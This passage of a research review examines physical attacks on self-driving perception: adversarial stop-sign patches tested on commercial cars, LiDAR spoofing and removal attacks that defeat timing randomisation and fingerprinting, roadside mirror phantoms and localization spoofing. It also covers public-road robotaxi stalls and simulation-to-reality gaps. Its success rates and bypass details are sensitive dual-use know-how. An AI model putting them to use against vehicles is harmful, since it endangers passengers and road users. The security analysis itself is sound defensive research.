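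Wang and colleagues tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They name five candidate models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but do not disclose which four they tested or which result belongs to which car. One car recognises only stop signs, two recognise only speed-limit signs, and one recognises both.

The researchers tried RP2, SIB and FTE, the same three attacks as in the simulated stop-sign study. The cars' software is secret, so they used transfer attacks, designing each one against a public detector, either YOLO v5 or Faster R-CNN, and testing whether it also worked on the car. Three attacks, two detectors and five pairings of car and sign make 30 combinations, and they ran each one three times. The cars drove at 5 mph across the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign. An attack succeeded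 if the car's display didn't show the sign when the driver needed it, meaning before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed-limit sign.

The cars displayed the clean signs in every run. Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded in all three, and both hid the stop sign from the car that recognises both types of sign. The overall success rate was 6.7 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent for transfer attacks in the original papers. The published rates also poorly predicted which attacks would work. FTE had the highest published transfer rate (89.8 percent) but failed in every run, while RP2 had the lowest (18.9 percent) and was one of the two attacks that succeeded.

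With only three runs per combination, an attack that fails every time could still have a true success rate of up to 63 percent, by the same 95 percent bound as in the section on measuring attacks. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably give the same results, because the car has many chances to detect the sign on each approach. They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. But this figure counts every car sold by the five candidate brands, one of which they didn't test, and assumes that each brand uses the same system in every model.

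### How remembering a sign changes the result

Wang and colleagues found that most of the cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears from view. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign, waited 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds and responded as they passed its former position. The fourth had lost it after 20 seconds. By comparison, the most persistent tracker in the simulated stop-sign study deleted a track after two seconds without a detection.

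With such a memory, the car has to detect the sign properly only once during the approach. Suppose it can detect signs from a distance $d$, drives at speed $v$ and needs $t$ seconds to memorise one. The approach then contains $m = d/(vt)$ stretches in which it could do so. If an attack succeeds in stretch $j$ with probability $f_j$, and the stretches are independent, the chances of hiding a real sign and of making the car display a fake one are

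$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j).$$

An attack that always works in the far half of the approach and never in the near half has an average success rate of 50 percent. Such an attack always fails to hide a sign, because the car memorises the sign in the near half, but always succeeds in creating a fake one.

Wang and colleagues applied this model to printed signs filmed outdoors, using attacks designed for the detector under test. SIB hid the sign from YOLO v3 in 87.1 percent of frames, but its estimated success rate against a car that memorises signs was 45.1 percent. The corresponding figures were 56.8 and 6.6 percent for RP2 on YOLO v2, and 47.5 and 5.2 percent for FTE on YOLO v5. FTE hid the sign in only 3.1 percent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the car would almost certainly memorise it there. The estimated success rates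 may be too low if something like glare affects the whole approach, because successes in different stretches would then tend to occur together.

Memory is probably not the main reason the attacks failed on the commercial cars, although Wang and colleagues suggest it may be a major factor. The car without a lasting memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the only car the attacks fooled has one. At least for the car without it, the attacks more likely failed because they were designed for public detectors and don't work on the manufacturer's own detector.

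The low test speed also made it easier for the cars to detect the signs. If a car detects signs from 30 metres and needs one second to memorise them, it has about 13 chances to do so at 5 mph but only two at 35 mph. An attack that works in 90 percent of these one-second periods would hide the sign on 24 percent of approaches at 5 mph and 82 percent at 35 mph. The same signs might therefore fool more cars at normal road speeds.

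The model also predicts that fake signs are a greater threat than hidden ones. SIB's fake sign fooled the detector in only about a third as many frames as its hiding attack, but the fake sign's estimated success rate with memory was 87.6 percent. Wang and colleagues did not test fake signs on the four cars.

This kind of memory works because signs don't move. It would help little with pedestrians or other cars, because their positions a few seconds earlier are a poor guide to where they are now.

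The two successful attacks fooled the car's sign recognition, but Wang and colleagues recorded the car's display, not its braking, so the tests don't show that the attacks changed how the car drove. A driver who sees the stop sign can also still stop. Because the software is secret, the tests can't show whether a failed attack had no effect on the detector or fooled it too briefly to succeed.

### Spoofing lasers and newer LiDARs

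Most earlier LiDAR spoofing experiments used the same sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) examined nine LiDARs released between 2016 and 2021.

Sato and colleagues found that earlier studies had underestimated what a laser can do to the VLP-16. Those studies typically assumed 60 to 200 false points within about eight degrees. With better equipment, Sato's team injected more than 6,000 points over more than 80 degrees from up to 10 metres away. A nearby car produces about 2,000 points and spans 15 degrees, so an attacker can imitate its full outline without exploiting a weakness in the detector. This undermines defences such as CARLO, which assume that a phantom has too few points to look like a solid car. An 80-degree spread would also be enough to place phantoms on both sides of a lane, as the planner attacks described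 earlier require.

The phantom's distance still varied by about 35 centimetres from scan to scan. At 10 scans per second, a jump of that size looks like movement at 3.5 m/s, so an attacker who wants the phantom to approach smoothly depends on the tracker to even out the jumps.

Earlier studies had also assumed that an attacker can put false points wherever they want. Sato and colleagues measured injection on seven LiDARs and found that this was possible only on the VLP-16. The slightly newer VLP-32c fires two pulses at once, so false points appear in pairs at the same distance. Each of the other five has one of two features that manufacturers introduced to stop nearby LiDARs from interfering with each other.

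One is timing randomisation, in which the sensor slightly varies when it fires each pulse. An attacker who can't predict the pulse places the false point at the wrong distance, with an error of

$$\Delta d = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}$$

for a timing error $\Delta t$, where $c$ is the speed of light. An error of 10 nanoseconds moves the point by 1.5 metres. The other feature is pulse fingerprinting, in which the sensor sends pulses in a recognisable pattern, such as a pair with a certain gap, and ignores echoes that don't match.

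To test whether these features also protect the detector, the researchers added simulated phantoms with the measured errors to a KITTI scene. Detectors trained on KITTI detected the phantom car in 80 to 100 percent of cases without randomisation, and in 16 to 34 percent on average with it. But the result depends heavily on the training data. The same type of detector detected the phantom every time when trained on nuScenes, while the version from Apollo did so in only 10 percent of cases. Fingerprinting reduced the success of phantoms by only about 3 percent. It still let through about 100 false points, which is enough for many detectors to report a car.

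Removal attacks need less precision because the attacker only has to scatter an object's points. Sato and colleagues developed a removal attack called HFR, which floods the sensor with pulses that don't have to match its timing. In a physical test, Apollo's detector missed five real, stationary cars for more than ten seconds. The attack worked against both the sensor and the detector, but no vehicle was driving during the test.

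The researchers then used their measurements to simulate Apollo 7.0 driving towards a stationary car at 40 km/h. They ran each setting ten times and saw no collisions without an attack. The table shows the share of points that HFR removed in the attacked part of the view, and the number of collisions when the attack began 18 metres from the stationary car.

| LiDAR | Protective feature | Points removed (%) | Collisions in 10 simulated runs |
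|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 78 | 10 |
| VLP-32c | Two pulses at once | 72 | 10 |
| Livox Horizon | Timing randomisation | 80 | Not simulated |
| Robosense Helios | Timing randomisation | 25 | 10 |
| Hesai XT32 | Fingerprinting | 2 | 0 |

Timing randomisation therefore did not prevent crashes from removal attacks. The low figure for the Helios is misleading because this sensor has an unusually tall field of view, and the attack removed far more points in the part of that view that matters for driving.

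Fingerprinting prevented the crashes. With the XT32's level of protection, the attack still hid the car from a detector in up to 32 percent of cases, but the vehicle never hit the car, whatever distance the attack started from. Sato and colleagues think the tracker probably kept following the car when the detector missed it.

The attack's timing mattered more than its duration. When it began 10 metres from the car, there was at most one collision in ten runs, presumably because the vehicle was already braking. A vehicle travelling at 40 km/h and braking at an ordinary 3 m/s² has to start about 21 metres from the car to stop in time, so an attack that begins at 18 metres comes near the start of braking. At a constant 40 km/h, the vehicle would cover those 18 metres in 1.6 seconds.

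Sato and colleagues could not test the LiDARs that companies such as Waymo build for their own vehicles, or sensors that use a longer laser wavelength, so the results may not apply to those.

### Removal attacks at 60 km/h

The study of nine LiDARs did not examine whether an attacker could keep a laser aimed at a moving vehicle. In earlier physical tests, the target approached at no more than 5 km/h and the laser was at most 15 metres away. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built a roadside system that found a LiDAR from 110 metres away and followed it as the vehicle approached at 60 km/h.

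HFR succeeded at least 96 percent of the time until the vehicle was 20 metres from the object, which the researchers give as the vehicle's braking distance. A vehicle travelling at 60 km/h needs to brake at 6.9 m/s² to stop in 20 metres. At that speed, it takes 5.4 seconds to go from 110 to 20 metres away, which is 54 scans at 10 scans per second. If the 96 percent refers to individual scans, only about two of the 54 would show the object, and a tracker that needs four detections in a row would almost never create a track.

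The study also weakens the case for fingerprinting. The researchers designed A-HFR, a new version of the removal attack that uses partial knowledge of when the sensor scans each direction. On all three commercial LiDARs they tested, it removed more than 96 percent of points in an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high, even with fingerprinting. By the formula in the section on LiDAR spoofing, a 20-degree sector centred on a car 1.8 metres wide hides the whole car until the approaching vehicle is 5.2 metres away. The driving simulation in that section assumed sectors of only 5 or 10 degrees.

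A-HFR succeeded every time against the vehicle at 60 km/h until the distance fell to 40 metres. This alone would not make a crash unavoidable, and the attack would have to keep working at closer range to cause one. If the car reappeared at 40 metres and the tracker needed 0.4 seconds to create a track, the vehicle would have 33 metres left and could stop by braking at 4.2 m/s².

At 60 km/h, the researchers also injected at least 1,000 false points, using an attack that has to match the sensor's timing. Timing randomisation still blocks such attacks, so they mainly threaten vehicles with older LiDARs.

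### A crash under Autoware at 5 km/h

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues also attacked a small automated vehicle running Autoware.ai, an older generation of Autoware. They describe this as the first LiDAR spoofing test on a vehicle that a driving stack was controlling. Under the removal attack, the vehicle failed to detect an SUV-sized mock-up and drove into it.

Sato and colleagues ran the removal test at night on a private road. They kept the speed to 5 km/h to avoid damaging the equipment, as they explain on the project's website. The vehicle had a VLP-32c, which has neither timing randomisation nor fingerprinting.

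The low speed makes aiming easier, but the attack has to last longer. A vehicle travelling at 5 km/h can stop within about 13 centimetres braking at 7.5 m/s². Even if the tracker takes 0.4 seconds, the vehicle moves less than 70 centimetres between the first detection and a full stop. The crash therefore suggests that the mock-up stayed hidden almost until contact, unless Autoware.ai reacted much more slowly.

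The researchers showed that they could fool the sensor and hide objects over a long approach at 60 km/h, but their evidence that a hidden object can lead to a collision comes from tests at 5 km/h. A vehicle running Autoware.ai would plausibly crash at 60 km/h too, since it would have no track to brake for, but this also depends on the road. The roadside system assumes a straight, flat road and a LiDAR at a known height, so a bend, a hill or a passing lorry could interrupt the attack.

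*From Lab to Road*, a later journal article by Suzuki, Sato and colleagues (2025), covers carrying out and detecting these attacks at high speed and long distance. It has the same nine authors as the earlier study, so it is not an independent replication.

Other researchers disagree about how practical the threat is. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes spoofing as hard to sustain against moving vehicles, because it requires precise aiming, exact timing and continuous contact with the sensor. The 60 km/h tests are evidence that spoofing can be sustained against a moving vehicle, and HFR doesn't need exact timing. It does need continuous contact, because the sensor's data return to normal when the laser stops. By contrast, *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) argues that existing protections against HFR are too weak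 to prevent consequences such as missed pedestrians.

### Spoofing the vehicle's position

A laser can also affect localization, which many vehicles perform by matching each LiDAR scan to earlier scans. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, injected a false wall whose distance kept changing, which made the software match the wrong points and misjudge the vehicle's movement. Earlier attacks had worked mainly in places with few distinctive features. In a real-world demonstration in a place with many such features, the moving wall disrupted the position estimate and the older methods had no effect.

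The attack's measured outcome was an error in the estimated position rather than a lane departure. Nagata and colleagues cite errors of 0.29 metres on ordinary roads and 0.74 metres on highways as enough to cause a vehicle to leave its lane. These are essentially the lane margins from the road-patch study in the previous section. Whether a vehicle would drift that far depends on how much its planner relies on LiDAR to locate the vehicle. As a defence, Nagata and colleagues propose comparing the estimate with motion sensors inside the vehicle, which a laser can't affect, and switching to those sensors when the two disagree. This detected attacks with more than 90 percent accuracy.

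### A real vehicle that braked for a mirror phantom

Timing randomisation and fingerprinting do not protect against the roadside mirrors covered earlier, because every point in the phantom object comes from the sensor's own pulse. Yahia and colleagues tested such mirrors on a real vehicle, using materials that cost tens of dollars. According to Bouferroum and colleagues, whose team includes Yahia, the phantom passed through the vehicle's perception and planning software and made the vehicle brake unnecessarily.

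This is direct evidence that a mirror can make a real vehicle brake, but it is hard to judge how serious the effect was. Bouferroum and colleagues don't give the speed, the number of trials or the name of the driving stack in their summary of the experiment, so we can't tell how often this happens or how hard the vehicle brakes. Needless braking from walking pace would rarely endanger a driver behind, but at 30 km/h it could cause the rear-end collisions seen in the simulated mirror test.

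The mirror can also affect driving when the detector doesn't report a car. Some stacks keep an occupancy grid, a map of the cells around the vehicle that contain LiDAR points, and the planner avoids occupied cells whatever the object is. Bouferroum and colleagues note that the phantom can stop the vehicle through this grid even if the detector labels it only as "unknown". Counting how often the detector reports a car would therefore underestimate the effect on driving.

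Bouferroum and colleagues also tested their filter, MirrorGuard, on nine recordings of the real attack. It removed 96.3 percent of the phantom vehicle's points and left 99.99 percent of the 22.9 million other points untouched. The filter therefore works on data from a real sensor, but the researchers tested its effect on driving only in simulation.

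## Stops and crashes recorded on public roads

Robotaxis sometimes stop on passable public roads, as simulated vehicles do, and protesters have deliberately made them stop. Most of these cases are well documented. Crash records are less useful for judging perception attacks because they seldom show what the vehicle's software detected.

### Traffic cones on the bonnet

In July 2023, Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous group in San Francisco, published a video urging people to put traffic cones on the bonnets of empty robotaxis. California's Public Utilities Commission was about to decide whether Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, and Cruise, then owned by General Motors, could expand their services. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) lists robotaxis blocking buses and emergency vehicles among the group's complaints.

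A car with a cone on its bonnet switched on its hazard lights and stayed where it was. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* reports dozens of cases by August 2023. Mission Local followed activists who stopped a Waymo and a Cruise within 45 minutes. They said company crews could arrive in as little as ten minutes. Cruise told Taylor that the protest had little effect on its fleet. The commission approved the expansion in August.

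Neither company told KQED why a cone on the bonnet disables the car. The planner may keep the car stopped because an object is so close, or the cone may block a sensor and trigger a safety check. Either way, the cone is real, so this isn't a phantom. The case also differs from the planner flaws that Wan and colleagues found by search, because their attacker had to keep objects out of the vehicle's way. A human driver would also stop, then get out and remove the cone, but a driverless car has nobody to do that.

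The protest shows that some people want to stop robotaxis and are willing to act. They used the cheapest tool available, and it worked without their needing to know anything about the software.

### A robotaxi stuck among cones in Arizona

Waymo's best-known stall near traffic cones involved no attacker. It happened in Chandler, Arizona, during a filmed ride that Wan and colleagues cite. Hawkins (2021) reported it on 14 May 2021 in *A Driverless Waymo Got Stuck in Traffic*. Cones closed a lane at an intersection, and the minivan stopped. According to the BBC's *Waymo self-driving taxi confused by traffic cones flees help*, the vehicle then moved into an open lane and repositioned itself so that it blocked the road entirely. After workers removed the cones, it stood still for a few more minutes, then drove off just as the roadside crew arrived. It stopped at more cones and drove off again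 before a human driver took over.

Wan and colleagues found no official explanation, but Waymo gave the passenger a partial one. It said the vehicle had asked for help and the remote team had "provided incorrect guidance", as quoted in Engadget's *Waymo had to rescue an autonomous van*. This explains why the situation got worse, but not why the vehicle needed help. The planner probably caused the first stop. Wan and colleagues suspected this because the car's display was correct.

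### Dark traffic lights in December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

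Waymo (2026) told the Public Utilities Commission in a filing that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area for at least part of the time between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, an average of almost two per vehicle. After over 96 percent of these stops, the vehicle drove on by itself, and staff retrieved the rest manually. Waymo notes that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as congestion. A later account by the county's transport authority, SFCTA, probably confuses stops with vehicles when it refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

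The vehicles coped for the first few hours. Requests began to exceed the usual volume markedly at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at 5:55. A simple calculation shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. If vehicles send $\lambda$ requests an hour and the remote team can answer only $\mu$, a request sent $t$ hours after the overload began has to wait

$$W = \frac{(\lambda-\mu)\,t}{\mu}.$$

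If requests exceed capacity by, for illustration, 20 percent, the wait reaches 12 minutes after one hour. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote workers it has per vehicle. The formula also does not account for waiting vehicles making no new requests, which slows the growth of the wait.

Lost connections may have added to the delays. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, which the vehicles need to reach remote staff. In its answer to the commission, Waymo attributed the slow responses to the volume of requests and didn't mention connectivity.

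Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Independent (*Waymos blocked roads and caused chaos during San Francisco power outage*) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. He is right about the backlog of requests, but the rule that made the cars wait was part of their software. Waymo has since changed how the vehicles apply that rule. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so vehicles there ask for confirmation less often, and it has added an alert for sudden increases in requests.

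The stops also caused harm that a simulation counting only collisions would not record. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way, and robotaxis that hindered firefighters at two fires. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold.

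The power cut affected hundreds of vehicles across a large area. A few boxes or cones would affect far fewer, so the power cut doesn't show how easily an attacker could overload remote staff.

### Stalls and failures to stop in 2026

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads in Wuhan, China. Gioino (2026) reports that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m., reported no injuries and suspected a system failure, according to Caixin Global (2026). The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) mentions a video that appeared to show a resulting collision on a highway.

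Police were still investigating the cause the day after the stall (The Express Tribune, 2026). Because so many vehicles stopped at once in different places, a fault in something they share, such as a server or a connection, seems more likely than an object on one road. Baidu also makes the Apollo stack used in many of the simulations, but "system failure" is too vague to link the stall to any flaw that researchers found in Apollo.

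Two later stalls in San Francisco had visible causes. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reported that around a dozen Waymos got stuck among crowds and closed roads after the 4 July fireworks, and that some ran out of battery. In November, Waymos stopped on flooded streets and blocked intersections. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported that the company paused its service in the city.

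The floods illustrate two errors a planner can make: stopping too often and driving into danger. In May, Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and another later did the same in Atlanta despite a software update. In San Francisco, vehicles stopped in the water while other cars drove around them. It is uncertain whether the update made them more likely to stop.

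Also in November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Three robotaxis did so on 5 November, according to Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). In a simulation, these incidents would count as failures to stop. The DMV didn't say in its statement whether the perception system failed to detect the workers and equipment or the planner misjudged where the vehicle could go.

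The table separates the stalls by the cause that the evidence best supports.

| Stall | Planning rule | Perception error | Remote support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandler, 2021 | Probably caused the first stop | Unlikely, since the display was correct | Wrong guidance made it worse |
| Cones on bonnets, 2023 | Possible | A blocked sensor is possible | Could not remove the cone |
| San Francisco power cut, 2025 | Waiting for confirmation | Probably not the main cause | Overloaded, and perhaps disconnected |
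| Wuhan, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| San Francisco fireworks, 2026 | Not needed to explain it, since roads were blocked | None reported | Crews and tow trucks had to clear vehicles |
| San Francisco floods, 2026 | Probable | Possible, if vehicles misjudged the depth | Unknown |

None of the stalls is clearly due to a perception error. This supports the simulations' finding that a vehicle can stall even when it detects its surroundings correctly, but it doesn't show that perception errors are rare. A brief phantom, like the one in the mirror simulation, would stop a vehicle for only a second or two, which is too short to meet the commission's two-minute threshold for a stoppage and unlikely to make the news.

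### Unexpected braking in driver-assistance cars

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has received complaints about short, needless braking. In February 2022, it opened an investigation into Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y from the 2021 and 2022 model years, after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about cars that braked suddenly while driver assistance was on. The investigation covered about 416,000 cars, which is less than one complaint per thousand cars, and NHTSA knew of no resulting crashes or injuries at the time. The same month, it opened an investigation into unexpected emergency braking in Honda cars after 278 complaints, six of which alleged a collision.

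These figures can't be turned into a crash rate, because many drivers never complain and those who crash are probably more likely to. But they suggest that unexpected braking often ends without a collision, unlike in the mirror simulation. A real driver following the car may leave a larger gap, and the supervising driver can press the accelerator to cancel the braking.

An attack would also be hard to pick out among these complaints. A driver whose car brakes on an empty road can't tell a software fault from a phantom that someone created with a laser or a mirror, and would probably report both in the same words.

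### No confirmed perception attack, and why that is weak evidence

The official records of these events contain no stop or crash attributed to a deliberate perception attack. Three of the four records concern stalls: Waymo's filing on the power cut, San Francisco's reply and SFCTA's account of the hearing. The fourth, an analysis for the California State Assembly, describes an October 2021 crash in which a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a road divider and a traffic sign. NHTSA investigated, and Pony.ai later issued a recall, attributing the crash to a false alarm in the software's own checks that had switched the driving system off.

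These records are a narrow set compared with the crash reports that companies have had to send to NHTSA since 2021 and the collision reports that California's DMV requires. None of the four documents describes a search of those larger collections, so they can't rule out that such a crash is on file.

Even a complete search might find nothing, because a crash report typically gives the place, the speed, the damage and a short description of the collision. A report may record that a vehicle braked and the car behind hit it, but not whether the detector had reported an object in an empty lane. To find out, someone would have to examine the company's stored sensor data, and even then false laser returns might look like an ordinary sensor fault.

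San Francisco's records of the power cut show how much such sources can miss. The city identified 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo recorded 1,593 stops over a similar period, and SFCTA counts at least 63 manual retrievals. The city says its figures for disrupted public transport are far too low because staff were busy running the service. Part of the gap between reports and stops may have other explanations, since many of the stops probably bothered nobody and one report could cover several vehicles.

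Suppose attackers make $n$ attempts, each attempt causes a crash with probability $p$, and investigators recognise the cause of such a crash with probability $q$. If the attempts are independent, the probability that the records contain no recognised attack is

$$(1-pq)^n .$$

A lack of recognised attacks in the records could mean that attacks fail or that nobody recognises them. For example, suppose hypothetically that attackers made 20 attempts, each with a 50 percent chance of causing a crash, and that each crash had a 5 percent chance of being recognised as the result of an attack. There would be ten crashes on average, but a 60 percent chance that the records contained no recognised attack.

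There may also have been almost no attempts, because someone who wants to stop a robotaxi can use a traffic cone, and someone who wants to injure its passengers has simpler methods than aiming a laser at a moving sensor. If nobody has tried, the absence of crashes is not evidence about whether an attack would work.

The absence of recorded attacks is some evidence that crude attacks are not frequent. A printed patch, an altered traffic cone or a mirror stays at the scene, where police or the company's crew could find it. If such objects were causing many crashes, somebody would probably have noticed. The absence is much weaker evidence against laser spoofing, which leaves nothing behind.

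## How far simulated outcomes transfer to real vehicles

Public-road records can't show whether perception attacks cause crashes, so most of the evidence still comes from simulation. Some researchers who attack driving stacks argue that simulated results agree closely with physical tests. Researchers who compare simulators with each other, or with a physical car, have found that only some results transfer.

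### Where the claim of close agreement comes from

In their stop-sign study, Wang and colleagues state that results in the SVL simulator "can highly correlate" with the same setup in the physical world. They cite the earlier road-patch study by Sato and colleagues and planner study by Wan and colleagues, but they are not independent confirmation because all three studies share at least one author.

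Both earlier studies include a physical test that agreed with the simulation, but neither test covered the whole process from sensor input to vehicle motion. When Sato and colleagues tested their Toyota, the false lane came from a recording of the simulated attack, so the test covered steering and safety features but not whether a real camera would produce the same error. Wan and colleagues gave Autoware real LiDAR data, but a person was driving the car, so the test did not cover Autoware's control of the vehicle.

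Agreement in one setup is also not a correlation. Let $x_i$ be the crash rate in simulation under condition $i$ and $y_i$ the rate with a real vehicle. The correlation coefficient is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}} .$$

With only two conditions, attack and no attack, $r$ equals 1 whenever the simulated and real rates both rise, even if the attack raises the simulated rate from 0 to 100 percent and the real one from 0 to 5 percent. To support the claim, researchers would need matched tests at several speeds or with several patches, including some in which the attack sometimes fails.

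Wang and colleagues did not rely on SVL's graphics for their main result either, since they injected detection rates measured on a real road.

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) claim in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* that weaknesses found in simulation "reliably transfer to physical systems". They tested three driving systems built on vision-language models, which take in images and produce text. In the CARLA simulator, they placed an adversarial image on a bus shelter to make the models recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian. In a second scenario, they placed an image on a billboard to make the models recommend turning into a concrete barrier. The models recommended the dangerous action in 74 to 76 percent of frames, compared with 4 to 6 percent without the images.

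Fernandez and colleagues support the claim about transfer by citing a 2017 paper on adversarial examples in the physical world and a 2020 paper on PhysGAN, a method for generating such examples for driving. Neither paper can have tested these three systems, which date from 2023 or later. Fernandez and colleagues call tests with physical displays on a closed course critical future work in their conclusion. They also report no crash rate, so it is uncertain how often the recommendations would have led to a collision, even in simulation.

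### Comparing a virtual car with a physical one

*Mind the Gap!* (2021) describes a more direct test, which compared a small-scale physical car with its digital twin, a simulation built to match that car. The researchers used both adversarial examples and abnormal data not designed as an attack. Even with a faithful twin, they found critical shortcomings that made virtual results differ from physical ones.

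The researchers also identified tests that don't need to be repeated physically, either because the simulated and physical outcomes were the same or because the driving model's uncertainty in the simulator helped predict the physical outcome. Researchers who study attacks could use this to decide which simulated crashes most need a physical test. However, a model car is much lighter than a full-size vehicle, so tests on one can't confirm a simulated braking distance.

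*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) repeated tests of a driver-assistance system in two physics-based simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, to find out how much the choice of simulator affects the results. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) cites several studies that found the same test can give inconsistent results in different simulators. The gap between the MetaDrive and CARLA results for independent emergency braking may be an example, although the attacks, speeds and openpilot versions also differed.

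One remedy is to run the same scenario in two simulators and trust a failure more if it occurs in both. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) tested this for lane keeping and found that two general-purpose simulators together predicted failures on a digital twin better than either did alone. The digital twin is also a simulation, so the result is only indirect evidence about real cars.

Agreement between two simulators is also weaker evidence when both make the same mistake. Suppose each wrongly shows a crash in 20 percent of safe scenarios. Both would be wrong in only 4 percent if their errors were independent, but still in 20 percent if the errors came from a shared assumption, such as a perfectly printed patch.

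### When one simulator gives two answers

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails when repeated with the same settings. Simulation tests can be flaky even with a fixed random seed and a deterministic physics engine, which in theory make every run identical. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists causes including physics calculations, image rendering and programs that run at the same time.

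Estimates of flakiness in simulated driving tests vary widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues, who found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports a share of 1 to 5 percent, depending on how the researchers defined a failure.

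They discarded the flaky tests, which is reasonable when building a dataset but risky when studying attacks. A scenario is most likely to be flaky when the vehicle barely stops in time or barely crashes, and in those cases a small perception error can decide the outcome.

A few repeated runs can easily miss such variation. If a vehicle crashes with probability $p$ in a given scenario, the probability that $k$ independent runs all give the same result is

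$$p^k+(1-p)^k .$$

For $p = 0.2$, two runs agree 68 percent of the time, five runs 33 percent and ten runs 11 percent.

This makes some results in the study by Sahu and colleagues hard to interpret. Transfuser's driving score stayed at 100 when they simulated medium electromagnetic interference in every fourth camera frame, but fell to 21.6 when they did so in only every eleventh frame. They suggest that the coloured strips from the interference may have covered important parts of the scene in some runs and not in others. With one result per setting, chance is an equally good explanation. Such randomness can make an attack seem more or less effective than it is, though it doesn't consistently bias crash results in either direction.

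### Sensor rendering

Wang and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between simulation and a real road for one type of attack, RP2 on the YOLO v2 detector. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the detector missed the stop sign. The simulated and printed patches come from similar training methods but may not be identical.

| Distance (m) | Clean sign, road | Broadly trained patch, simulation | Original patch, road | Critical-range patch, simulation | Critical-range patch, road |
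|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 0 | 99 | 42 | 7 | 6 |
| 5–10 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 37 | 45 |
| 10–15 | 29 | 0 | 24 | 68 | 58 |
| 15–20 | 69 | 1 | 65 | 81 | 99 |
| 20–25 | 100 | 59 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Of the four patches, only the two for the critical range gave fairly similar results in simulation and on the road. Between 15 and 20 metres, the detector missed the attacked sign in only 1 percent of simulated frames, but on the road it missed even the clean sign in 69 percent. The simulated sign was evidently much easier to detect at that distance, perhaps because the virtual camera had a different resolution or field of view. A simulation with these images would understate how often a vehicle runs the sign, with or without an attack.

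Rendering can also make an attack more effective than it would be on a real road. A virtual patch has exactly the colours that the attacker calculated, without faded ink, glare or dirt. Fernandez and colleagues prepared their images for brightness changes of up to 10 percent and shifts of up to 5 pixels, but real conditions can vary much more. LiDAR simulations have a similar bias if they assume that a laser removes every point in its target area.

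Simulations tend to overestimate how often attacks cause crashes when the attack is idealised, and to underestimate it when the virtual object is easily detected. Researchers can find out which effect is larger by measuring the detection rate for the unattacked object in the simulator and on the road.

### Vehicle dynamics and timing

A small error in the simulated brakes can change the outcome when a vehicle barely stops in time. Suppose the simulated vehicle decelerates at $a$ and stops just short of an obstacle, but the real vehicle manages only $a'$. Starting from the same point at speed $v$, the real vehicle hits the obstacle at

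$$v_{\text{impact}} = v\sqrt{1-\frac{a'}{a}} .$$

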